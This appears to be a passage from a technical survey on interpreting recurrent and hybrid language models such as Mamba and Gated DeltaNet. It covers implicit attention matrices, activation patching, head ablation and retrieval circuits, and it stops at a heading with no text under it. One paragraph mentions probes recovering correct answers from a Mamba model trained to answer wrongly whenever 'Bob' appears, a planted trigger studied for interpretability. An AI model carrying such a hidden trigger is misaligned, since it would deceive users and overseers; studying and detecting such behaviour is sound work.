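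A search for previous-token heads in a model with short convolutions may find none, even if the model does induction well. Researchers can look for the same function in the convolution filters and ablate it by setting the filters' lag-one weights to zero. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports adding more short convolutions to both transformers and linear models to pass on information from immediately preceding tokens with little compute. If designers adopt this more widely, previous-token heads could become rarer in softmax layers too.

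Convolutions also fix the basis of the keys. Nazari and Rusch prove that the delta rule gives the same output if a head's queries and keys are rotated together. The convolution rules out most of these rotations because each channel has its own filter, and a rotation that mixes channels would separate them from their filters. A single key coordinate can therefore have a meaning in a Gated DeltaNet head, unlike in a classic head, so a researcher can reasonably ask what a particular key channel responds to.

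### Normalisation and output gates

Most of these layers normalise what they read from memory and multiply it by a gate, but the order varies. Mamba-2, introduced in *Transformers are SSMs*, applies the gate first, while Gated DeltaNet normalises first, as *DeltaTrace* (2026) describes.

If the layer normalises each head's result separately, doubling all of a head's weights has no effect on its output. The normalisation partly replaces the missing softmax denominator, since only the relative sizes of the weights matter. A head therefore cannot keep its output small just by giving every token a small weight, because the normalisation scales the result back up. In Gated DeltaNet, a gate applied after the normalisation can suppress the head's output. Researchers comparing how much different heads contribute should therefore measure their outputs after both the normalisation and the gate.

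Splitting a head's output by source token requires holding both the scale factor and the gate fixed. As in gated softmax heads, the gate makes the OV circuit depend on the current token. Mamba-2's gate uses SiLU, which can exceed 1 or fall to about −0.28, so it can also amplify a dimension or reverse its sign.

Normalisation can also distort the results of a head ablation. In *Transformers are SSMs* (2024), the normalisation works on groups of channels, and a group may contain several heads. Zeroing one head before this step changes the scale of the others in its group. Ablating after the normalisation, just before the output matrix, avoids the problem.

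### What counts as a head

Mamba-1 has no heads in the usual sense. It runs a separate recurrence for every channel, with a single number as the value, while all the channels in a layer share the counterparts of queries and keys. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) describes a small vision model with 384 channels per layer, where a comparable transformer has three heads. A 370-million-parameter Mamba-1 language model has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,024 dimensions. With the usual doubling inside each layer, it has 98,304 channels, each with its own attention-like pattern, which is too many to inspect one by one. Channels in the same layer have closely related patterns, though, since they differ only in how strongly they write each token and how fast they forget.

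Mamba-2 groups channels into larger heads. Each has its own values and one decay number per token, and heads in a group share queries and keys. *Transformers are SSMs* calls this arrangement multi-value attention, and it is the reverse of GQA:

| Design | Separate for each head | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| GQA | Queries, output matrix | Keys and values, within a KV group |
| Mamba-1 channel | A one-number value, decay rates, step size | Queries and keys, across the layer |
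| Mamba-2 head | Values, decay, step size | Queries and keys, within a group |
| Gated DeltaNet head in Qwen3-Next | Values, decay, write strength | Queries and keys, between two heads |

The step size in the table is a positive number that sets how strongly the layer writes a token. Each Mamba-2 head therefore has the weight

$$A^{h}_{ij} = (q_i\cdot k_j)\;\times\;\text{a positive number that depends on } h$$

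Heads in the same group all use the same QK circuit, so two of them can never give the same token weights of opposite sign, and if one scores a token at exactly zero, so does the other. They differ in how long they retain information, how strongly they write and what they copy. The question for induction is therefore which head still retains the matching token and copies it usefully, not which one does the matching.

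Sharing queries and keys across heads appears to harm a recurrent layer less than sharing values. Koren and colleagues trained simplified Mamba-2 models with different sharing patterns and a fixed total number of channels. Layers whose heads shared queries and keys but had separate values matched a single-head layer at recall, while both patterns with shared values did worse. They note that the language-modelling results for full Mamba-2 models follow the same order. This is not evidence against GQA, which keeps every past key and value instead of compressing them into a fixed-size memory.

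In Qwen's Gated DeltaNet layers, "number of heads" can refer to two counts. Each of these layers in Qwen3-Next has 16 heads for queries and keys and 32 for values, with 128 dimensions per head. Every value head has its own 128 × 128 memory, decay gate and write strength, so the value head is the natural counterpart of a query head in a softmax layer. The model has 36 of these layers, so it has 1,152 memories and 576 sets of queries and keys. Yao and colleagues count 2,304 recurrent heads in Qwen3.8-27B.

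Two value heads with the same queries and keys can differ more here than in Mamba-2, because the delta rule lets each head erase at its own rate. In the earlier example, a head with a write strength of 1 would return only $v_2$, while a head with a write strength of 0.5 would return a mixture. The two heads' weights on the same token can also have opposite signs.

As with GQA, researchers have to specify which kind of head they ablate. In Qwen3-Next, zeroing one query head removes the output of two value heads, while zeroing one value head's output removes only that head.

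### Implicit attention matrices

Since every recurrence above unrolls into a weighted sum over tokens, researchers can compute the weights and treat them as an attention pattern. Ali and colleagues did this first for Mamba-1. For one channel, the weight on token $j$ at position $i$ is

$$\tilde A_{ij} = \sum_{m=1}^{N} C_i[m]\,\Big(\prod_{l=j+1}^{i}\bar A_l[m]\Big)\,\bar B_j[m]$$

where $C_i$ is the query, $\bar B_j$ is the key times the step size, and $\bar A_l[m]$ is the decay of state coordinate $m$ at token $l$. They then applied a transformer technique called attention rollout. It averages the matrices of all channels in a layer, adds the identity to represent the residual stream, and multiplies the results across layers. In a second version they weighted the layers by gradients, to explain one particular output class.

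Ali and colleagues tested both versions on image classifiers, where the resulting maps scored about as well as those for transformers of similar size. But the matrix covers only the recurrence, not the convolution or the gate. Averaging over channels also loses information when positive and negative weights cancel. If a token has a weight of 0.5 in one channel and −0.5 in another, the average is zero, although both weights may strongly affect the output.

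Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, added the missing parts. Each becomes a matrix, and the layer's implicit attention matrix is their product:

$$H = G\,\tilde A\,Z\,M$$

Here $M$ applies the convolution, $Z$ accounts for the activation after it, and $G$ applies the output gate. Mamba-2 needs one more matrix on the left for the normalisation. Because $\text{SiLU}(z) = z\cdot\text{sigmoid}(z)$, the activation multiplies by a known number for a given input. The product of the matrices reproduces the token mixing exactly for that input. It explained models better than the earlier matrix did, on both images and text. The same approach also works for other recurrent designs, such as Griffin and RWKV.

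Wolf and colleagues left out the linear layers that do not mix tokens, including the output matrix. Their matrix therefore measures how strongly a channel draws on each token, but not what reaches the residual stream. Two channels with large weights might write in opposite directions and cancel out.

### LaTIM

*LATIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) computes a vector rather than a weight for each pair of tokens. The vector $T_i(x_j)$ is the part of a Mamba layer's output at position $i$ that comes from token $j$, after the gate, the normalisation and the output matrix. Summing these vectors over all $j$ should reproduce the layer's output. *LATIM* then reduces each vector to a single score, using either its length or how much closer it brings the sum to the full output.

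The obstacle is the activation after the convolution, because SiLU of a sum is not the sum of the SiLUs. LaTIM approximates it by applying SiLU to each token's share separately. If two neighbouring tokens contribute 1 each, the true value is 1.76 and the approximation gives 1.46. The error is larger when the contributions cancel. If they are 2 and −2, the true value is 0 but the approximation gives 1.52.

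| Part of the layer | Ali and colleagues | Wolf and colleagues | LaTIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Convolution | No | Yes | Yes |
| Activation after it | No | Exact for the given input | Approximate |
| Gate and normalisation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Output matrix | No | No | Yes |

Pitorro and Treviso first tested LaTIM on small models trained to repeat a string of 50 tokens, where each copied token should draw on its source or an immediate neighbour. They measured average precision, which is 1 if a method ranks every expected pair above all others. For Mamba-2, LaTIM with vector lengths scored 0.86, compared with 0.49 for the matrices of Ali and colleagues. The gap was much smaller for Mamba-1, at 0.41 against 0.36.

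The LaTIM paper compared the scores with human-made word alignments on German-to-English translation. LaTIM's error rate was between 0.44 and 0.52 in four models, against 0.84 or 0.85 for the earlier matrices. These figures come from the best layer of each model, and picking that layer requires already knowing the correct alignments. With all layers combined into one map, LaTIM did worse than the competing method MambaLRP on Mamba-1, with error rates of 0.68 and 0.69 against 0.50 and 0.47.

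The approximation error grew with depth, from 0.21 on average in the first third of a 48-layer model to 0.57 in the last third. Pitorro and Treviso also continued training the model without the activation, which makes the decomposition exact. Translation quality (83.3 against 83.4) and alignment error (0.46 against 0.47) hardly changed. The approximation therefore did little harm on this task, though the result might differ on a task where neighbouring tokens often cancel.

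Both tests compare the maps with the tokens a person would expect the model to use. They don't show that removing a highly scored token changes the answer, and an accurate map would score badly if the model solved the task in an unexpected way. LaTIM also sums over all the heads in a layer. In Mamba-2, the vectors would be easy to split by head, because the output matrix adds the heads together just as in MHA.

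All three methods hold the queries, keys and decay gates fixed, as the freezing trick does with attention patterns. A token gets credit for the value it supplies but not for its influence on how the layer treats other tokens. This omission matters more in a recurrent layer than in a softmax layer. A full stop that closes the decay gate can erase the memory of the whole preceding sentence, but LaTIM would credit the full stop only with its own small contribution.

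The delta rule adds another such influence, since each token can also erase what others have stored. Pitorro and Treviso suggest that their method could extend to DeltaNet, with the unrolled weights given earlier replacing Mamba's. DeltaTrace already covers Gated DeltaNet by passing contributions backwards through each memory update, including its gates.

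## Do patching and head ablation find circuits in recurrent models?

An implicit attention matrix shows which tokens a recurrent layer draws on, but only an intervention can show whether the answer depends on them. Researchers have patched and ablated a range of recurrent models, mostly from the Mamba family, and found circuits that resemble those of transformers. Methods that replace the output of a layer or head work with little change, but cutting the connection between two particular tokens is much harder. Claims that one or two heads are responsible for a whole ability need careful interpretation, because the results depend on what else the experimenter removed first.

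### Four transfer tests from 2024

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, used a harder, three-name version of the IOI task. If Ana, Ben and Cleo go to the office, and Cleo and Ana give someone a necklace, the model has to answer "Ben". In Mamba-370m, a Mamba-1 model with 48 layers, they replaced each layer's input at each position with its value from a prompt in which one name was different. Replacing the inputs to layers 0 and 39 had the largest effects.

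They then tested which layers move information between tokens. They fed every layer's convolution inputs from the altered prompt, so that no layer could pass on the correct names, and restored the layers one at a time until accuracy reached about 90%. Layers 15 and 39 were in every set of restored layers that reached this accuracy, but layer 0 was missing from 82% of them. Layer 0 therefore seems to matter mostly for processing each token separately, which an ordinary ablation could not have shown.

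In layer 39, the convolution shifts each name one position forward before the recurrence stores it. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso averaged the stored vectors for each name. When they subtracted one name's average and added another's, the model preferred the new name more than 95% of the time.

Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, patched activations between prompts about different people, such as Michael Jordan and Pelé, to see where Mamba-2.8b recalls which sport each played. Across 400 facts, the activations that mattered were at the last token of the name in early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. Transformers show the same pattern. The recurrence's output mattered only at the prompt's last token, as attention does in transformers. But no part of Mamba mattered only at the name's last token, as MLP outputs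 do in Pythia-2.8b, so the components within a layer have different roles in the two designs.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, looked for the induction circuit in Mamba-130m, which has 24 layers. They replaced one layer's recurrent state, just before the repeated token, with the state from a prompt in which a different token had followed the first occurrence. These are the resulting changes in the right answer's logit, averaged over 128 prompts:

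| Distance between the two occurrences | Layer 12 | Layer 17 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +0.63 | −9.65 | −2.02 |
| 16 | −0.54 | −8.09 | −1.81 |
| 32 | +0.79 | −8.73 | −1.48 |
| 64 | −2.18 | −10.16 | −0.99 |
| 128 | −1.94 | −8.44 | −0.66 |

Layer 17 accounts for most of the effect at every distance. Wang and colleagues name layer 20 as the secondary layer, but layer 12 has a larger effect than layer 20 at the two longest distances. Layer 20's contribution shrinks steadily with distance, as expected if its memory decays faster.

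The circuit differs in one respect from the single-layer version described earlier. In *copper kettle beside the copper*, the single-layer version would store the pair "copper, kettle" at "kettle", while layer 17 would store it one token later, at "beside". Patching the recurrence's input at the later position lowered the correct answer's logit by 9 to 17, while patching it at the position of "kettle" did almost nothing. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found the same shift for names, and neither team knows why it happens.

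These three studies locate layers and positions but not heads. Swapping a layer's whole recurrent state is like swapping a transformer layer's entire KV cache, and it cannot show which of the layer's channels holds the information.

The fourth test covered methods that don't require access to a layer's internals. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried steering vectors, which are added to the residual stream to encourage a behaviour, and probes that read a model's knowledge or next-token prediction from intermediate layers. Most of these methods worked on Mamba and RWKV, another recurrent design, though steering was sometimes weaker than in transformers. For example, probes could still recover the right answer from a Mamba model trained to answer wrongly whenever the prompt mentioned "Bob".

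Paulo and colleagues also steered the recurrent state directly. Adding a "use French" vector to RWKV's state once, at the last token before the reply, made the model write a whole story in French, because the state carries the change forward. Steering the state and the residual stream together had less effect than the sum of steering each separately, perhaps because steering the residual stream already changes the state.

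### Gather and aggregate heads

In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) searched for individual heads. Their main test is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, in which the model must output the letter of the right option. A model can have learned the answer and still fail because it cannot find the matching letter.

In one of their questions, about the central node of a wireless network, option B is "Access Point". Two kinds of head connect this answer to its letter:

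1. At the line break that ends each option, a *gather head* attends to the tokens of that option and writes a summary of them. The line break after option B now holds both "B" and "Access Point".
2. In a later layer, an *aggregate head* attends from the end of the prompt to the four line breaks, gives the most weight to the right option's, and copies its letter.

The circuit resembles induction, but the aggregate head probably reads the gathered summary through both keys and values, using the keys to choose an option and the values to copy the letter.

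To find these heads in Llama-3.1-8B, Bick and colleagues removed layers from the end of the model. They could remove 14 of the 32 before MMLU accuracy collapsed. In the last two remaining layers, they identified a gather head (head 22 of layer 16) and an aggregate head (head 24 of layer 17), and zeroed the other 62 heads in those two layers. With both heads in place, this pruned model scored 66.3%, close to the full model's 68.1%. With either head missing, it scored about 25%, the same as guessing.

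As a control, Bick and colleagues also measured the average score on six tests of knowledge and common sense, which stayed at 39% throughout. Guessing would score about 33%, and the full model scores 68.5%. The pruned model was already so close to guessing that its score could not fall much further, so this control is weak evidence about whether the two heads do anything besides retrieval.

### How pruning exaggerates a head's importance

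Suppose three heads each add 2 to the logit of the right answer, and the model needs only 1 to choose it. Removing any one head doesn't change the model's answer. But if an experimenter has already removed two, removing the third makes the model fail the task. The pruned experiment is therefore good evidence that the two heads it kept are sufficient, given the earlier layers, but poor evidence that the full model needs them.

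Bick and colleagues also ablated the same heads in the full model. The task was to look up a value in a list of 20 word–number pairs, where guessing would be right about 5% of the time.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Heads intact | Gather head removed | Aggregate head removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned model, MMLU | 66.3% | 24.4% | 25.6% |
| Full model, looking up one of 20 pairs | 85.6% | 76% | 62% |

In the pruned model, ablating either the gather head or the aggregate head eliminates all of the above-chance accuracy. In the full model, ablating the gather head eliminates about 12% of it, and ablating the aggregate head about 29%. A 29% loss is large for one of 1024 query heads, but other heads evidently perform much of the same function.

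The comparison also changes the task, which could explain some of the difference. Bick and colleagues ran a more closely matched experiment, removing retrieval heads from the full model and measuring MMLU accuracy. Removing ten heads lowered accuracy from 68.1% to 61.9%, and removing twenty lowered it to 38.1%. Knowledge scores fell much less, from 68.5% to 64.8% with twenty heads removed. They are a meaningful control here because they started high enough to show a large drop.

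It is unclear whether those heads include the original pair. The paper's ranking of retrieval heads for Llama-3.1-8B lists none from layer 17 and no head number above 23, although each layer of that model has heads 0 to 31. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B has 24 heads per layer, so the list may be for that model instead.

The formatting of the prompt affects how important a head looks. When Bick and colleagues ended their lookup prompts without a space before the answer, single heads had clear effects with 20 or 30 pairs. When they added the space, which is more natural, similar effects appeared only with much longer lists. They suggest that with the space, the model spreads the lookup over more heads.

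### The same two steps in Mamba models

Bick and colleagues repeated the pruning on two recurrent models. Llamba-8B is a Mamba-2 model trained to imitate Llama-3.1-8B. Falcon-Mamba-7B is a Mamba-1 model, so its "heads" are single-number channels. In each, they kept only a few heads or channels in the last two layers of the pruned model. The last four columns give MMLU accuracy.

| Model | Kept in the last two layers | Both steps | Aggregate only | Gather only | Neither |
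|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 gather head, 1 aggregate head | 66.3% | 24.4% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| Llamba-8B | 1 gather head, 2 aggregate heads | 58.9% | 42.2% | 38.0% | 29.8% |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 4 gather channels, 4 aggregate channels | 52.3% | 35.9% | 39.4% | 25.0% |

Like Llama, both recurrent models do best with both the gathering and aggregating steps, but they keep some ability with only one. Other layers may already do part of either step.

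To test this more directly, Bick and colleagues wrote the recurrence as an implicit attention matrix and blocked parts of it, so that gather heads could read only within each option and aggregate heads could read only the positions where options end. They report that this did not lower MMLU accuracy in any of the three models, which is good evidence that the heads work as described.

Bick and colleagues conclude that recurrent heads are individually weaker. By their count, Llama keeps 98% of its MMLU score with one aggregate head, Llamba keeps 95% with two, and Falcon-Mamba keeps 86% with four. But these counts use different units, because a Llama head averages value vectors of 128 numbers, while four Mamba-1 channels carry four numbers in total. Measured by width, Falcon-Mamba's aggregation is the most concentrated of the three.

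The attention maps also differ. Llama's aggregate head concentrates its weight on the line breaks, while the Mamba heads also put weight on neighbouring tokens. Bick and colleagues attribute this spread to the fixed-size state, which makes abrupt changes from one token to the next difficult. But some of the spread could be useful. If the convolution stores a summary one token late, as it does in the induction circuit, a head should read the token after the line break.

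Their other evidence for weaker heads comes from the full Llamba-8B, where removing 30 retrieval heads lowered MMLU accuracy only from 60.7% to 58.1%. They take this as a sign of redundancy. But they chose those heads with the lookup task, and the three heads that MMLU accuracy depended on in the pruned Llamba are not among the 50 most important for lookup. The ablation therefore probably left those three in place. It also did some harm, raising perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 4.1 to 7.4. Ablating the three MMLU heads in the full Llamba would be a better test.

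### Putting attention heads back, and taking them out

If recurrent layers aggregate poorly, replacing one with attention should help. Bick and colleagues tested this on another version of Llamba, with each Mamba-2 layer trained separately to reproduce the output of the corresponding Llama layer. This version scored 64% on the knowledge tests, where Llama scored 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, where Llama scored 67%.

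They then put Llama's original layers back one at a time. Most made no difference or lowered the score, but layer 17 raised it to 50%. Putting back only head 24 of that layer raised it to 44%, and adding head 27 brought it to 50%, so these two heads account for the layer's whole gain. Heads 24 to 27 share one KV head, so ablating that KV head in Llama would also remove heads 25 and 26.

The swap identifies what the layer-by-layer training failed to copy. It does not show that Mamba-2 layers cannot aggregate, since the ordinary Llamba-8B reaches 60.7% on MMLU without attention. The 50% score also leaves half of the gap to Llama unexplained.

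The last model, Zamba2-7B, is a hybrid of Mamba-2 layers and a few attention layers. Bick and colleagues zeroed the final row of the attention matrix in nine heads, which removes those heads' outputs at the last token but leaves their outputs at earlier tokens intact. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while the knowledge score stayed at about 70%. The paper's introduction to these experiments mentions six heads, but the detailed account lists nine.

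Bick and colleagues picked these nine Zamba2 heads for their effect on MMLU. When they removed heads in order of importance for the lookup task, they had to remove 60 to bring MMLU down to 36.2%. A gradual decline under ablation can therefore mean that the experimenter ranked the heads on the wrong task.

The experiment left the Mamba-2 layers untouched. It shows that Zamba2 needs its attention heads for this task, but not how much the recurrent layers contribute.

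### Do Mamba and transformers retrieve in different ways?

Arora and colleagues at first reached a different conclusion from Bick and colleagues. They trained small models to recall one of 32 key–value pairs, corrupted the key in the prompt, and then restored the original activation at one position, at the input to the second layer. The position that brings back the answer shows where the information is at that point. These are the probabilities of the right answer in their widest models:

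| | Attention | Mamba | DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 100% | 90.3% | 84.8% |
| Key corrupted | 4.8% | 4.9% | 1.3% |
| Restored at the value | 100% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Restored at the final query | 4.3% | 90.3% | 84.7% |

The attention model uses ordinary induction, so at this point the second layer still has to look up the value. In Mamba and DeltaNet, the answer has already reached the final query, so the first layer must have retrieved it. Arora and colleagues call this "direct retrieval".

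Bick and colleagues replied that shallow models trained on a synthetic task may learn different mechanisms from large models trained on natural text. This objection is reasonable, but the disagreement also shrank when Arora and colleagues patched inside Mamba's layers. In nine of the ten models that had learned the task to some degree, the first layer's convolution had moved the key's information to the token after the value, and the recurrence retrieved it from there. Together, these operations carry out the two steps of induction within a single layer, with the same one-token delay that Wang and colleagues found in Mamba-130m.

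"Direct retrieval" was therefore partly a result of where the researchers patched. A Mamba layer moves information between tokens in two ways, through the convolution and the recurrence, and patching at the layer's boundaries treats them as one step. Patching the input and output of an attention layer usually captures how it moves information between tokens, because it has only one way to do so.

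Arora and colleagues also designed a task in which keys and values need not be adjacent. Mamba could still learn this task without its convolutions, and it then used two layers, as a transformer does. Arora and colleagues suggest that this may explain the circuits that Bick and colleagues found in models trained on natural text. But those models have convolutions, and Mamba with convolutions still retrieved in one layer on the new task. It is still unclear why large Mamba models use two layers for retrieval.

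### Steering a bottleneck in Mamba

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for a place where Mamba-130M handles information badly, then tried to improve the model by changing activations there. They chose layer 20 because a measure of how each layer uses its parameters peaked there. Ablating layer 20 also changed the model's predictions far more than ablating layer 19 or 21.

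Mohan and colleagues defined "activation subspaces" within the layer by averaging hidden states over tokens, with weights taken from implicit attention matrices. There are 768 subspaces, which matches the width of the residual stream, so each seems to be a single coordinate. The team selected the subspaces that varied most across inputs and zeroed them one at a time. They then multiplied 435 of them by 5, because zeroing each one lowered next-token accuracy by at least 2%, and multiplied another 155 by 2.

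Mohan and colleagues report an average improvement of 8.27% across seven recurrent models and six benchmarks, after tuning the settings once per model on general text. In a test of finding one fact in a long passage, Mamba-130M's score rose from 84% to 92%. If the gains hold up, scaling activations is a way to improve a trained model with little compute.

The evidence for a narrow bottleneck is much weaker. The intervention scales 590 of 768 coordinates, about 77%, which is closer to scaling a whole layer than to repairing a small part of it. The paper's comparison of layers also raises doubts. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, steering layer 20 gave 72.5%, the same score as the unsteered model, and steering any other layer tested lowered it. Yet elsewhere the paper reports a 17.5% improvement on the same benchmark.

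That comparison covers layers 18 to 22 and omits layer 17, where Wang and colleagues found the main induction circuit in a Mamba of the same size. Steering layer 17 would show whether the proposed bottleneck is separate from the layer that does most of the copying. Mohan and colleagues also retrained Mamba with a modified design and got further gains, but they made seven changes at once, so the result doesn't isolate the bottleneck.

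### Which interventions need an attention pattern

Most of the interventions above replace, scale or remove a vector that the model already computes, so they work in any design with a residual stream. Zeroing the last row of an attention head's pattern, as in Zamba2, is one of these interventions, because it is the same as zeroing the head's output at the last token. Other interventions change how strongly one token influences another, so they need a token-to-token weight to modify.

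| Intervention | What it needs | In a recurrent model |
|---|---|---|
| Patching or ablating the output of a layer or head | The output vector | Works as in a transformer |
| Steering vectors and probes | The residual stream | Works, sometimes with smaller effects |
| Patching the recurrent state | The state at one token | Replaces everything the layer remembers |
| Stopping a token from reaching *any* later token | The token's input to the convolution | Works, but also affects the tokens in between |
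| Cutting the link between two tokens | A token-to-token weight | Needs the implicit attention matrix, and the convolution blurs the result |
| Limiting which tokens a head may read | The whole pattern | Needs the implicit attention matrix |

"Attention knockout" blocks one token from attending to another. Sharma and colleagues found no clean way to do this in Mamba, because the convolution mixes neighbouring tokens and then applies a nonlinear function before the recurrence stores anything.

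Sharma and colleagues replaced a token's input to the convolution with an average value, which stops the layer from passing that token's information to any later position. Blocking the words that specify the relation, such as "professionally played", in early and middle layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to half. Blocking the subject had its main effects in the earliest layers and again around layers 43 to 48. These results broadly match those in transformers. But the method also changes every position between the blocked token and the end of the prompt, so they could not determine whether the final token gets information directly from the subject.

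*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) later adapted attention knockout to both Mamba-1 and Mamba-2. The algebra shows what such a method can and cannot isolate. Let $c_j$ be what the convolution delivers to one channel at position $j$, and $\tilde A_{ij}$ the implicit attention weight. Removing position $j$ from the channel's result at position $i$ is then simple:

$$y_i \;\to\; y_i - \tilde A_{ij}\,c_j$$

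This is exact for the recurrence, but $c_j$ mixes token $j$ with up to three tokens before it. Token $j$ therefore also contributes to the next three positions, and removing it completely would require cutting all four, which would also remove parts of its neighbours. In the induction example, cutting only the position of "kettle" would have almost no effect, because layer 17 stores the pair at "beside". Someone who expected a transformer's circuit would wrongly conclude that the layer does not do induction.

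Like LaTIM, the formula holds the decay gates fixed, so it misses a token's effect on how long the layer retains information from other tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, lists tracing causal effects across state updates as one of the questions that earlier work on transformers did not address.

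## In hybrid models, can the attention heads be understood without the linear layers?

Attention heads in a hybrid model can be only partly understood without the linear layers (a term that here covers both linear-attention and state-space layers). A softmax head still has an attention pattern that shows where it reads, and hybrids can no longer retrieve facts from their prompts when researchers remove those heads. But the linear layers help build the query that determines what a head attends to. A circuit made up only of softmax heads would therefore show where the answer came from, but not how the model selected it.

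### The view that attention alone retrieves

Designers add softmax layers to hybrids because a linear layer's fixed-size memory limits its recall. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares 72 models trained with six kinds of linear attention and different shares of softmax layers. Recall improved markedly with a larger share of softmax layers, while language modelling hardly changed. The paper recommends one softmax layer for every three to six linear layers.

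Trained hybrids also seem to leave retrieval to their softmax heads, as Bick and colleagues' ablation of nine heads in Zamba2 suggested. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, went further and removed all the attention from three hybrids:

| Model | Attention layers | Heads per attention layer | How far back a head can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| RecurrentGemma-2B | 8 of 26 | 10 | 2,048 tokens |
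| RecurrentGemma-9B | 12 of 38 | 16 | 2,048 tokens |
| Jamba-Mini-1.6 | 4 of 32 | 32 | The whole context |

The models had to find one sentence, about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park, in up to 4,096 tokens of unrelated essays. Michalak and Abreu kept only the $k$ heads with the lowest entropy and zeroed the outputs of the rest. Entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention:

$$H = -\sum_{j} A_{ij}\log_2 A_{ij}$$

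The paper describes these as the lowest-entropy heads across all layers. But $k$ only goes up to the number of heads in one layer, and the model is back to normal at that value, so $k$ must count heads per layer.

With no attention heads left, all three models scored zero. Repeating the context and question, a prompting trick meant to help recurrent models, did not restore retrieval. Jamba still retrieved almost perfectly with five heads per layer (about 15% of the total). That figure is rough, because elsewhere the paper describes a decline that begins below 27 heads per layer and a sharp drop at six. Because the method chooses heads afresh as the model runs, the result means that about 15% of the heads are enough at any one step, and they need not be the same heads each time.

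Low entropy is a doubtful sign of a retrieval head. A head that puts 95% of its attention on the first token and spreads the rest evenly over 1,000 others has an entropy of about 0.8 bits. A head that attends evenly to eight tokens of the hidden sentence has an entropy of 3 bits, so the method would keep the idle head and discard the useful one.

Results on two general benchmarks support that doubt. These are the changes in Jamba's scores, in points:

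| Heads kept per attention layer | MMLU | GLUE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −6 | −9.1 |
| 0 | −42 | −6.6 |

MMLU requires a model to match its answer to a letter in the prompt, so we should expect a large drop in score when retrieval fails. GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks such as judging sentiment, depends much less on this kind of retrieval. On GLUE, keeping five heads per layer gave worse results than keeping none. Michalak and Abreu take this as a hint that their method sometimes keeps the wrong heads, and suggest choosing heads by their weights instead.

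### A weak baseline, and an unexpected result

In a further test on RecurrentGemma-2B, Michalak and Abreu changed the attention weights separately for reading the prompt and for writing the answer. Some of the results were:

| Attention while reading | Attention while answering | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 50.3% |
| Normal | Hidden sentence blocked | 3.7% |
| Normal | Only the hidden sentence | 85.7% |
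| Off | Normal | 68.8% |
| Off | Hidden sentence blocked | 0.0% |

They conclude that the heads must be able to attend to the sentence while the model answers. The drop from 50.3% to 3.7% supports this, but the unmodified model scored only about half the available points, and several interventions raised its score. Those gains may come from removing distractions, so they are weak evidence of how a model that reliably retrieves information does so. Some prompts were also twice as long as the attention window.

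In the fourth row, attention was switched off for the whole prompt, so only the recurrent layers and MLPs had shaped the keys and values that the heads later read. The score still rose, so the recurrent layers may have helped prepare what attention retrieves. Michalak and Abreu conclude that these layers contribute nothing to retrieval, but none of their experiments removed a recurrent layer.

### Taking out the linear layers

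Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, removed linear layers and left the attention in place. Their prompts list eight pairs, such as "cherry=steel" and "mango=wood", then ask about one key and supply the start of the reply, so the next token has to be the value. They studied two Qwen3.5 models, which have three Gated DeltaNet layers for every softmax layer, and two Granite 4.0 models, which have 36 Mamba-2 layers and four softmax layers. All four models answered at least 99% of the questions correctly.

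Zeng and colleagues pruned later layers, as Bick and colleagues had done, to find where retrieval happens. In Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy stayed at chance until they included layer 19 (counting from zero), which recovered about two thirds of the full model's above-chance accuracy. Layer 19 is a softmax layer, which they call the reader.

They then tested each block of three consecutive linear layers in two ways. Removal sets the outputs of the block's linear-attention parts to zero at every position, leaving the MLPs intact. Transplantation is activation patching of the block's output at the last position, between two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions. Two blocks stood out:

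| Block in Qwen3.5-9B | Accuracy after removal | Reader's attention on the right entry after removal | Answers redirected by transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 1.00 | 0.83 | – |
| Encode (layers 0–2) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Address (layers 16–18) | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.99 |

Transplanting the Address output from another prompt made the model answer that prompt's question in 99 of 100 cases, although the question in its own prompt had not changed. Yet the model still answered every question correctly when the Address block was removed. The reader at layer 19 no longer located the right entry, but softmax layers 23 and 27 recovered the answer. The only visible effect on the output was that the right value's lead over an alternative fell from 23.8 to 11.6 logits.

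Ranking blocks by how much accuracy drops when they are removed puts Encode first and makes Address look unimportant, while transplantation gives the opposite ranking. Smaller models have no backup for their Address blocks, and removing those blocks cut accuracy to 0.13 in Qwen3.5-0.8B and to zero in Granite4.0-1B.

### What the Encode block contributes

The Encode result must be interpreted carefully, because removing a model's first layers damages almost everything, as the layer-0 ablations in Qwen2.5 did. Zeng and colleagues replaced the Encode block with a linear projection that treats each token separately. Retrieval accuracy returned to 1.00, although perplexity on ordinary text rose from 10.6 to 44.7. For this retrieval task, later layers need the Encode block to convert the embeddings into a form they can use, but not to move information between tokens.

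This also casts doubt on Zeng and colleagues' comparison of the Encode block to a gather head, which collects information from neighbouring tokens. A projection that processes one token at a time cannot do that, so some other layer must connect "mango" to "wood". The experiments do not identify that layer.

### The Address block builds the query

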